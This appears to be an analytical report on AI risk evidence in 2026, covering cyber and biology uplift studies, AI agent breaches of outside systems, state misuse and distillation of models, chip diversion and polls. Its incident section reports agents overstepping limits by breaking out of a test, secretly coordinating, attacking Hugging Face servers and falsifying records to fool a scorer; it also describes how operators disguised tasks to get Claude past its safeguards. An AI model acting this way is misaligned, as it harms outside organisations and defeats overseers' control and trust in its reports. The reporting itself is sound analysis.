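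How much a hostile state would gain from such a model depends on the skills it already has. A large intelligence service already employs people who can break into a weakly defended company, so the model would mostly let it attack more targets at once. A small state or a criminal group could gain more, since it may have nobody with those skills. AISI's simulation measures what the model can do alone and does not compare attackers with and without it.

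### Novices in a biology laboratory

Fear of AI-assisted biological weapons rests partly on written tests. In one study cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. In another, AISI found that non-experts using AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus, compared with a group using only the internet. But a person with a good plan may still be unable to carry it out.

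Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models help novices with biology work in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to complete tasks that model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked alone with no written procedures, and the staff who judged their samples did not know which group had produced them.

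The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a type used in gene therapy. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is far too small to distinguish from chance.

On other measures, people with AI did somewhat better. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. They also got further through the procedures and had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI hindered people, to 2.62. They made this estimate after seeing that few people had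 finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

Mistakes partly explain why the models did not help more. They often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials, and a novice may not notice such errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells.

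The trial was also too small to rule out a substantial benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Even a much larger trial would have measured only the models and users of mid-2025. Later models may make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences, and people may get better at asking for help and checking the answers. Developers can also connect models to specialised biology software or laboratory equipment. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. It would take another trial to establish whether later models give novices dangerous help. However, the trial was easier than real life in some ways, since participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

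Because its participants were undergraduates, the trial also provides more evidence about amateurs than about hostile states, which can hire trained biologists. Experts still disagree about whether AI mainly helps novices or makes skilled people more efficient, and the trial cannot resolve that disagreement.

### How the International AI Safety Report compares the evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* assesses both fears, and its judgements differ according to the danger.

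| Danger | Better-supported findings | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Criminals and state-sponsored groups use AI in their operations | Whether AI has made attacks more frequent or more severe overall |
| Biological weapons | Models match or beat experts on many written tests | How much this helps someone who still needs materials, equipment and practical skill |
| Loss of control | Models show early forms of some relevant abilities in laboratory settings | Whether these abilities and tendencies will develop into a real loss of control |

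Investigators can study real cyberattacks as well as simulations, but a rise in recorded attacks could reflect better detection rather than AI. Research on biological weapons faces legal limits, and governments keep secret much of what they know about other states' work. Developers have therefore had to act without clear answers. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all added safeguards to new models. OpenAI and Anthropic did so because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

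The report describes a wide split among experts on loss of control. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Laboratory tests have not resolved the disagreement. When models show worrying behaviour, they usually fail in basic ways or get caught, and a real loss of control would require them to combine several abilities over a long period.

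The fear of hostile use therefore has better evidence behind it than the fear of loss of control, at least for cyberattacks. This does not settle which deserves stricter rules, because the report treats loss of control as potentially extremely severe, though it is uncertain how likely it is. A legislator who wants evidence of actual harm before acting would start with cyberattacks, while one more concerned about the worst possible outcome could reasonably start with loss of control.

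## Incidents in which AI agents went beyond their instructions

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each acknowledged that their models had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission during research or testing. Unlike the blackmail tests, these cases involved real systems. But most of what outsiders know about them comes from the companies responsible, which largely decide what to disclose and when.

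### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented case is the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI published a technical report on it on 26 August. The same day, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two of its employees and one employee of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

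The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each agent had to use one specified flaw to retrieve a piece of data called a "flag" from a program on a separate test machine. The instructions ruled out any other method. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. It relied on an isolated environment to contain the models.

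Many of the tasks were impossible, which OpenAI had not intended. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken into using the specified flaw. In OpenAI's testing, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another.

On 7 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. The next day an agent with an impossible task worked out that it could leave messages in a store of software packages that all the agents shared. About 1,200 agents eventually used this improvised message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest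 ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, with fewer safeguards than the public version has.

Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. A large share of them stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the others the next day, before OpenAI knew that its agents had attacked anyone.

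Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data had been affected. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI, where agents had by then gained administrator access to a group of the company's research computers. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. OpenAI discovered that it was responsible when it learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled some of them because of the break-in (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI made this public on 21 July.

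OpenAI had received earlier warnings. Agents had been leaving one another notes since May, and around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to agents taking the ExploitGym test, but the people on call advised that the test could continue. A week later the agents' activity crashed the shared software store, and investigators found that agents had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. Its managers had not realized that the agents were working together. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on these missed signals, and OpenAI accepts that some of them could have led it to act sooner.

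### What the investigators concluded about motive

OpenAI attributes the attack to "reward hacking", which means finding an unintended way to score well on a task. It says the agents were looking for solutions to the test and inferred that Hugging Face might host them.

METR reached a somewhat different conclusion. According to Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, within four hours the agents could cheat on any task by calculating its correct flag. But they had inferred from a paper about the test that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject flags obtained by cheating. METR found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how this scorer worked. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, so the agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks.

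An agent that already has the answers and studies how to avoid detection comes closer to undermining oversight than one that merely cheats by stealing answers. At least 20% of the agents whose records METR examined showed a clear interest in altering those records, and about 7% managed to falsify small parts of them. In the cases METR saw, the agents' written reasoning was about fooling the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI likewise found little evidence of attempts to mislead human reviewers.

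METR found that the agents had recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and even that it was unethical. They joined in because the research into cheating seemed useful to the whole group and because they tended to help other agents that asked. This contradicts early coverage such as Fortune (2026), which reported in July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". Fortune also quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and he may well be right that the agents did not aim to cause damage.

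METR's investigation was limited to six days at OpenAI's offices and to seven questions and a range of dates agreed in advance. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says that it removed nothing else important to the conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The records were far too long for three people to read, so they used this access to have AI agents do most of the reading. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that they were unreliable and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reviewing.

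The investigators also did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI did study the training and found that it had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating and for probing systems they were not supposed to touch. The Decoder reports that METR wants outsiders to investigate such causes too, and to assess whether a developer's planned fixes would work, and expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

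### Other cases

OpenAI then began searching its records for similar behaviour. By 26 September it had alerted more than 100 organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). The search covers 50 petabytes of data, which OpenAI says would take a person about 66 million years to read, so it uses AI, which costs more than $500,000 a day. newmoney's *AI agents*, a Greek news report, adds that an alert does not necessarily mean agents broke in or saw private information, because OpenAI sends one even when it is unsure whether the information was already public.

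Zahn reported in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* that OpenAI had alerted four Australian government bodies by late September. The case that drew the most attention in Australia involved a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that OpenAI's agents had gained unauthorised access to the portal in June, and a parliamentary hearing followed in October. OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had also obtained unpublished historical data on bushfires from a New South Wales government website in June.

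The agents also took 53 images that users had shared with ChatGPT and uploaded them to outside hosting sites, where anyone with the link could open them, according to *Kullanıcıların ChatGPT'ye yüklediği fotoğraflar ortalığa saçıldı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü. OpenAI could not warn the users because it had removed the information linking the images to their accounts.

At the other three companies, the incidents began with tests that people had set up wrongly. Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had broken into another company's systems and changed them. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, Meta said that Irregular, an outside firm running the test, had mistakenly given the model internet access. A similar error let one of Google's Gemini models reach the internet, where it used public information and guessed passwords to enter three companies'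 systems.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had breached three organisations during tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In one case, according to Punto Informatico's *Agenti AI fuori controllo, cosa sapere prima di usarli*, the testers had invented a target whose name matched the web address of a real company.

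In the most recent case, which is much smaller, OpenAI disclosed on 18 November that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true* reports that OpenAI suspects, but is not sure, that this was a side effect of training models to resist prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads).

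| Date (2026) | Developer | Harm | Cause | Delay before disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From April | Anthropic | Access to three organisations' systems | Misconfigured tests | Three to four months for the earliest |
| June | OpenAI | Access to Medicare statistics portal | Agents exceeded their tasks in training or testing | About three months |
| June | OpenAI | Access to unpublished bushfire data | Agents exceeded their tasks in training or testing | About four months |
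| July | OpenAI | Code run on 41 Hugging Face servers, private data and code copied | Agents broke out of a test after staff missed warnings | 10 days |
| By August | Meta | Changes to one company's internal systems | Testing firm's misconfiguration | Unclear |
| Unclear | Google | Access to three companies' systems | Misconfigured test | Unclear |
| Unclear | OpenAI | 53 users' images placed on outside sites | Agents uploaded them from the research environment | Unclear |
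| Autumn | OpenAI | None, as the email scripts never ran | Uncertain, possibly a side effect of training | A few weeks |

The Hugging Face case became public fastest, probably because the victim noticed the break-in and announced it first. When only the developer knows about an incident, it can take months for the public to find out.

### Loss of control or careless testing

Some experts regard these incidents as early losses of control. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said at a conference in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening. He pointed out that OpenAI had lost control of both the agents and part of its own computing infrastructure. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, gave her personal view in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, calling the attack "a major warning shot."

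California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), the complaint dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as "science fiction fantasies". It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found (KPBS, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

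No court has yet ruled on these claims. A state seeking damages needs to show that a company was at fault, while a company defending itself has an interest in presenting the problem as industry-wide. In the same complaint, Bonta also warns of "a future loss-of-control event" that could put any product with an internet connection at risk.

If the incidents come from poor configuration and containment, they should mostly involve openings left by mistake, occur in tests with safeguards turned off, and become rare once companies fix their testing. If developers are losing control of their models, agents should also break out of carefully built environments by finding previously unknown flaws. The behaviour should appear in ordinary work as well as in hacking tests, and come back after each round of fixes as models improve.

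The Meta, Google and Anthropic cases mostly fit the first reading. People had left the models connected to the real internet during security tests. If a tester accidentally gives an invented target a real company's address, a model that attacks that company is arguably following its instructions.

OpenAI's agents are harder to explain this way. They escaped in July by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, after the company had fixed an earlier one. The first known attempt came on 8 May, when an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet task that relied on online files it could not open. Nobody had asked it to attack anything, but it tried to break through to the internet to get the files, and failed. OpenAI also found that this kind of probing became more common over part of the research model's training, a tendency that better isolation would not have removed.

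There is evidence on the other side even in OpenAI's case. The company had given many agents the same credential for the shared software store, and its staff let the test continue after the June alert. In later experiments, it found that giving the models the standing instructions and software used in its products could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This finding is preliminary and comes from the company with the most to gain from it. Standing instructions also help only if models follow them, and some of the agents in July spent days trying to get around an instruction to use only the specified flaw.

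The two readings are largely compatible. People's mistakes gave the agents the opportunity that active loss of control requires, and at least some of their tendency to exploit it came from training. OpenAI concluded that the break-in was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI* report on the August findings. Careless testing therefore explains most of what the other companies have disclosed, but only part of what happened at Hugging Face.

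The email scripts appeared after OpenAI had added new safeguards, which slightly supports the more worrying reading. But the agent never ran them, and a single case cannot show a trend. Seeing whether fixes last will provide better evidence than anything available so far.

### What case reports cannot show

None of these reports shows how often agents go beyond their instructions. Even for the Hugging Face attack, the percentages vary widely depending on which agents are counted. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and 1,200 of them, at most about 6%, used the message board. Nearly 60% of those 1,200 joined the attack. METR also looked at the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and more than 90% of them joined. People can choose among these figures to alarm or reassure an audience, but none of the figures applies to an agent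 booking flights or writing ordinary software.

Headline totals are even harder to interpret because they count different things. California says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI has alerted more than 100 organisations, but one agent can affect several. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents, many of which may be trivial. The totals also depend on how hard a company looks for incidents. OpenAI has reported more cases than its rivals, but it is also searching an enormous archive.

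To estimate how often agents take unauthorised action, researchers also have to count the runs in which nothing went wrong. The UK's AI Security Institute did this in a set of tests on the live internet and found unauthorised action in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, according to *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026). With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 15%, and it applies only to the models, tasks and instructions tested.

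Details also change as people retell a story. Pennsylvania is one of 15 states demanding records from OpenAI. Its attorney general's press release, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, states that the company "released" an experimental model in July, which gives readers the impression that the public had been using the model that drove the attack. The model was internal, and OpenAI never meant to release it.

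By November some people were ready to suspect AI agents of causing unrelated failures. After disruptions at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and the Federal Aviation Administration, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said on television that someone he knew in the technology industry suspected superintelligence was the cause. Mullin was 98% certain that the failures were not cyberattacks. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports more ordinary explanations, including a router installation at the aviation agency, a software bug at JPMorgan Chase and a shortage of network capacity at Microsoft.

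## Reports of hostile states using or acquiring AI

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI could establish that the agents were its own. When the suspect is a foreign state, investigators also have to work out who gave the orders, and the best-informed people often have reasons to keep quiet. Politicians and journalists often conflate three claims about such states: that they use commercial AI in their operations, that they copy or steal American models, and that they obtain chips the United States does not let them buy. Each claim needs separate evidence, because proof that a state smuggled chips would not show that it hacked a ministry.

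### The GTG-1002 campaign

The best-known case of a state using commercial AI is GTG-1002, an espionage campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The operators picked the targets, which included companies and government agencies. They told Claude they worked for cybersecurity firms and were running defensive tests, and they split each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, writing code to exploit it and exploring the network behind it. A person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in.

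Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, judging by the volume, speed and pattern of its requests. This measures how much the AI did, not how important each task was. A model can catalogue hundreds of services while a person makes one decision, and people still decided when to move from scouting to attack and which data to steal. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reported that other researchers soon disputed the figure.

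Anthropic confirmed successful intrusions at only "a handful" of the roughly 30 targets and did not name the organizations breached. Claude's mistakes also slowed the attackers, who had to check its results because it reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. Anthropic considers such errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

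Anthropic had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, but the company's 13-page report does not explain why. The report also omits indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check their systems for the same attacker. University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* lists these indicators first among the missing details. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, made the same complaint to CyberScoop and added that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf".

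Anthropic had already conceded Beaumont's second point, since its report says the operation relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools. The missing indicators are harder to excuse. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold them, such as protecting victims, but readers had only the company's word for who attacked, how many attacks succeeded and how much the AI contributed.

### Later reports from companies and governments

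Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) provides better evidence for a Russian case. It describes a group, GTG-20006, that the company links to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for hackers whom Western governments connect to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine, and stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. It also tampered with hotel Wi-Fi so that it could deliver malware to guests who connected.

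This time Anthropic named the malware and published indicators. Microsoft had also described the hotel Wi-Fi method in July 2026, so a second company had seen the technique. The match gives outsiders much stronger support than they had for GTG-1002, but it does not prove that the Russian government ordered the attacks. Reuters still called the campaign "suspected Russia-linked" in a story The Straits Times published as *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

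Another case in the same report shows how hard it can be to tell a state's operations from those of its citizens. Anthropic traced the group, GTG-10007, to Chinese-speaking operators who probably live in Changsha, two of them undergraduates. They ran automated programs that collected public material on foreign militaries, which fits the priorities of an intelligence service. But the victims of their hands-on intrusions were all inside China. They may have been contractors, aspiring recruits or students practising on whatever they could reach. Anthropic called the operation espionage but did not attribute it to the Chinese state.

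Reported state use of AI extends beyond hacking. Chinese military researchers used Claude to write 16 tools for suppressing Taiwan's air defences, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude*. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) says the September report also includes cases tied to Iran and Yemen.

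Other companies and governments drew calmer conclusions in 2025. OpenAI's October threat report described attackers using AI to speed up old methods, without gaining new offensive abilities from its models. Google had taken a similar view in January, but by November it reported malware that queried a language model while running, including a program that Russian military hackers had used against Ukraine. In May, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged that AI would almost certainly make parts of a cyberattack more efficient by 2027, and that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before then. Anthropic's later cases do not contradict the British forecast, since people still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

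### New abilities or faster methods

Security researchers call the extra harm that AI lets attackers do "uplift". Anthropic looks for uplift in speed, scale and depth. Speed and scale are easy to find in its cases. Midnight Blizzard and similar groups were phishing diplomats and stealing their email long before chatbots existed, so AI mostly let them do more of it with fewer people.

Speed can still change what an attack achieves. The Russian group's agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rewrote the code until it went undetected. Defenders normally slow attackers by recognising their tools, forcing them to build new ones. If attackers can rebuild faster than defenders can update, that defence loses much of its value, even though every step is familiar. Anthropic adds that this holds "at least in theory".

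The evidence that AI gives attackers new abilities is stronger for less capable attackers than for states. In the spring of 2026, a single French-speaking activist used Claude to attack European political parties, media and think-tanks, and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. Anthropic thinks such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. CyberScoop (2026) summarised the report as showing that AI had removed state hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals. If that is right, hostile states are only part of the problem.

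The GTG-10007 students may be an exception. In one month, their automated search for flaws in network equipment produced more than a dozen possible "zero-days", or flaws unknown to the manufacturer. Even good hackers have always been short of such flaws, so a state that could find them in bulk would gain an advantage. But the students' findings may not be real, given how often Claude overstated its findings for GTG-1002.

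Anthropic also studied 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used AI for offensive tools such as malware, according to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Anthropic concluded that the most dangerous users now stand out by how well they coordinate AI agents, not by technical skill. The study cannot measure how much Claude helped these users, because nobody knows what they would have managed without it. It also covers only the users Anthropic caught.

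### Copying American models

Most accusations that Chinese laboratories take American AI concern distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but American companies object to competitors doing it secretly, through fake accounts and in breach of the terms of service. Distillation imitates some of a model's behaviour without obtaining its weights, which would give the distiller the model itself. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think-tank, therefore overstated the case when he claimed in Mint's *American labs say China's AI tigers are copycats* that China is "in effect, stealing the weights of our best AI models".

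In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude (Liu, 2026, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*). MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these exchanges and DeepSeek for about 150,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying*. Anthropic's September report gives far larger numbers.

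| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges attributed by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The totals cover different periods, so they cannot be used to rank the companies. DeepSeek, for example, was copying at a much faster rate than Moonshot, though its total is lower. The totals also do not measure how much any Chinese model improved as a result of the copying.

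Anthropic also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing some of their customers' requests to Claude and saving the exchanges for training. One customer, which Anthropic thinks probably had ties to the Chinese military, was analysing camera footage of a single person in Chengdu. Another was handling data for an agency associated with Russia's defence ministry, and the requests exposed working credentials for a government database. These cases look more like commercial shortcuts than state operations, because a laboratory acting for the Chinese military would be unlikely to want to send its data to an American company.

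The US government sees more state involvement. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which accuses six companies of copying US models "likely with Chinese government awareness". That is a much weaker claim than saying the government directed the copying. Copying a rival for profit does not make a company a hostile foreign actor, although a government may later use what the company builds. The agencies warned that better Chinese models could strengthen military and cyberattack capabilities, according to ANI's *US NSA and other agencies warn China AI firms copying capabilities*. Anthropic adds that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to a model distilled from it.

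Some details of the advisory are imprecise. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. DeepSeek may have used GPT-5 for later versions. This error makes the list an unreliable guide to which model copied which, though it does not undermine the main charge.

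*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, reports that China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. The American agencies agree that the technique is legitimate, so defending it does not explain the fake accounts. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic later accused SenseTime as well, saying it had bought records of other people's conversations with Claude.

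The charge of double standards is partly fair. *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, from Computer Weekly, points out that American developers are also accused of training on other people's work without permission. This affects whether they deserve sympathy, but not whether the copying happened. Several accusers broadly agree that it did. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI made similar allegations to a House committee in February and accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation in September. Google also reported theft from its models but did not say who was responsible. It therefore seems likely that Chinese companies copied on a large scale, but it has not been proven that the Chinese state directed them.

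### Restricted chips

The best public evidence of chip diversion comes from a criminal case. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling. According to prosecutors, they had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, using false paperwork to hide that the chips were going to China. The case proves that smuggling happens, but it does not show how much of China's computing power depends on it or whether any of the chips reached the military.

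Policy also changes what counts as diversion. The Trump administration approved conditional sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China about a month after the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, visited Washington in December 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). In August 2026 Nvidia disclosed that the Chinese government was itself restricting some of these sales, which suggests that Beijing is not trying to acquire every American chip it can.

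Claims about particular laboratories are less well supported. In February 2026 Reuters reported that the administration believed DeepSeek had trained a model on Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips in Inner Mongolia, violating export controls. Officials may have good intelligence for this, but outsiders cannot check it. Chinese developers can also rent computing power in other countries without bringing chips into China. The chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, cited reports of this happening in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

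### The Nvidia hearings

Scott was opening one of two hearings on Nvidia in early December 2026. Huang had already spent nearly 12 hours under oath on 1 December in a closed session with leaders of two House committees, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). Gregory Meeks, a senior Democrat, told reporters afterwards that Huang had acknowledged that some American AI chips had been diverted to China, which he had previously denied, but had not specifically said he believed they were Nvidia's. This is one politician's account of a private session, so the transcript that lawmakers plan to release will be better evidence.

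At the public Senate hearing two days later, Huang testified that he believed Nvidia had "not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting" them, as quoted in Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026). Because this statement concerns what Nvidia believed, it could be true even if many chips reached China. When senators pressed him about one customer, the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed, Huang said he had not believed it was diverting chips and would continue to investigate.

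They also asked about his undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. US officials say she had contact with a Chinese spy agency, according to WXXI News. The attorney general said in November that the Justice Department had not determined whether she was a spy, and Jensen Huang denies giving her confidential information. AP's coverage is less careful, referring to "a suspected Chinese spy" and the possibility that the affair let more powerful chips reach Beijing.

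So far, the hearings provide better evidence that Congress is alarmed than that chips have been diverted. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Scott, a Republican, declaring that the committee was "of one mind" on national security. Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, went further and argued that Huang's conduct showed why Congress had to pass laws. Her argument required proof only that Nvidia could not be trusted to police itself, not that a particular chip had reached the Chinese army.

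### Why threat reports are hard to check

Companies choose which cases to include in their threat reports. Anthropic describes its cases as the "most notable and novel" it has found, rather than as typical, so readers cannot infer from them how often states misuse AI. State misuse could also be more common than the reports suggest, because companies see only what happens on their own services, and their reports would miss an intelligence agency that runs a freely downloadable model on its own computers.

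Governments can see more, but they protect their sources and usually publish conclusions without the evidence. Agencies and companies agree on distillation, but their agreement is weaker confirmation if the agencies relied partly on records the companies supplied.

Commercial interests are easier to spot, and both sides of the export-control debate have them. Anthropic competes with the laboratories it accuses. According to Liu, it has argued that copying on this scale requires advanced chips, which strengthens the case for export controls. The same facts could suggest that the controls are failing, since the laboratories found a cheaper way to catch up. Huang, who argues that banning sales would only strengthen China's chipmakers, once estimated the Chinese AI market at $50 billion.

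Anthropic's interest in the outcome is a reason to ask for evidence, but it does not justify dismissing the claim. Its reports also contain admissions that are bad for business, above all that spies used its product. Nor do its warnings always work in its favour. *Anthropic acuză Alibaba că a copiat modelul său Claude* (2026), a report in the Romanian newspaper Libertatea, states that Anthropic wrote to Scott and Warren about Alibaba's copying on 10 June 2026, and that two days later the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest models because officials feared that foreign military intelligence services would use them. Anthropic then had to block access to the models worldwide.

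Attribution is likely to get harder. Investigators used to treat an attack's sophistication as a sign of state involvement, but Anthropic no longer considers this reliable because AI has given lone criminals similar abilities. Attackers also use stolen accounts, so their activity appears to come from an innocent customer. Fake accounts do not always belong to one group either, and some that Anthropic traced to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

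## Polls of the public

Four national polls asked Americans about AI in September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face break-in and a few weeks before the congressional elections. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports on interviews with 2,051 adults between 16 and 18 September. Reuters and Ipsos polled 1,277 adults online during the four days ending 20 September, and The Straits Times reported the results in *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The AP-NORC Center (2026), run by the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. The Los Angeles Times reported its findings on AI in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Quinnipiac University Poll published *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 30 September.

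| Poll | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Concern that future AI systems could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat, 25% not |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times | Whether AI companies have done enough to prevent serious harm to society | 73% worry that they have not |
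| Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times | Whether slowing AI development would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad |
| AP-NORC, in the Los Angeles Times | The speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| AP-NORC, in the Los Angeles Times | Whether the government should ensure that AI stays under human control | About 80% call it extremely or very important |

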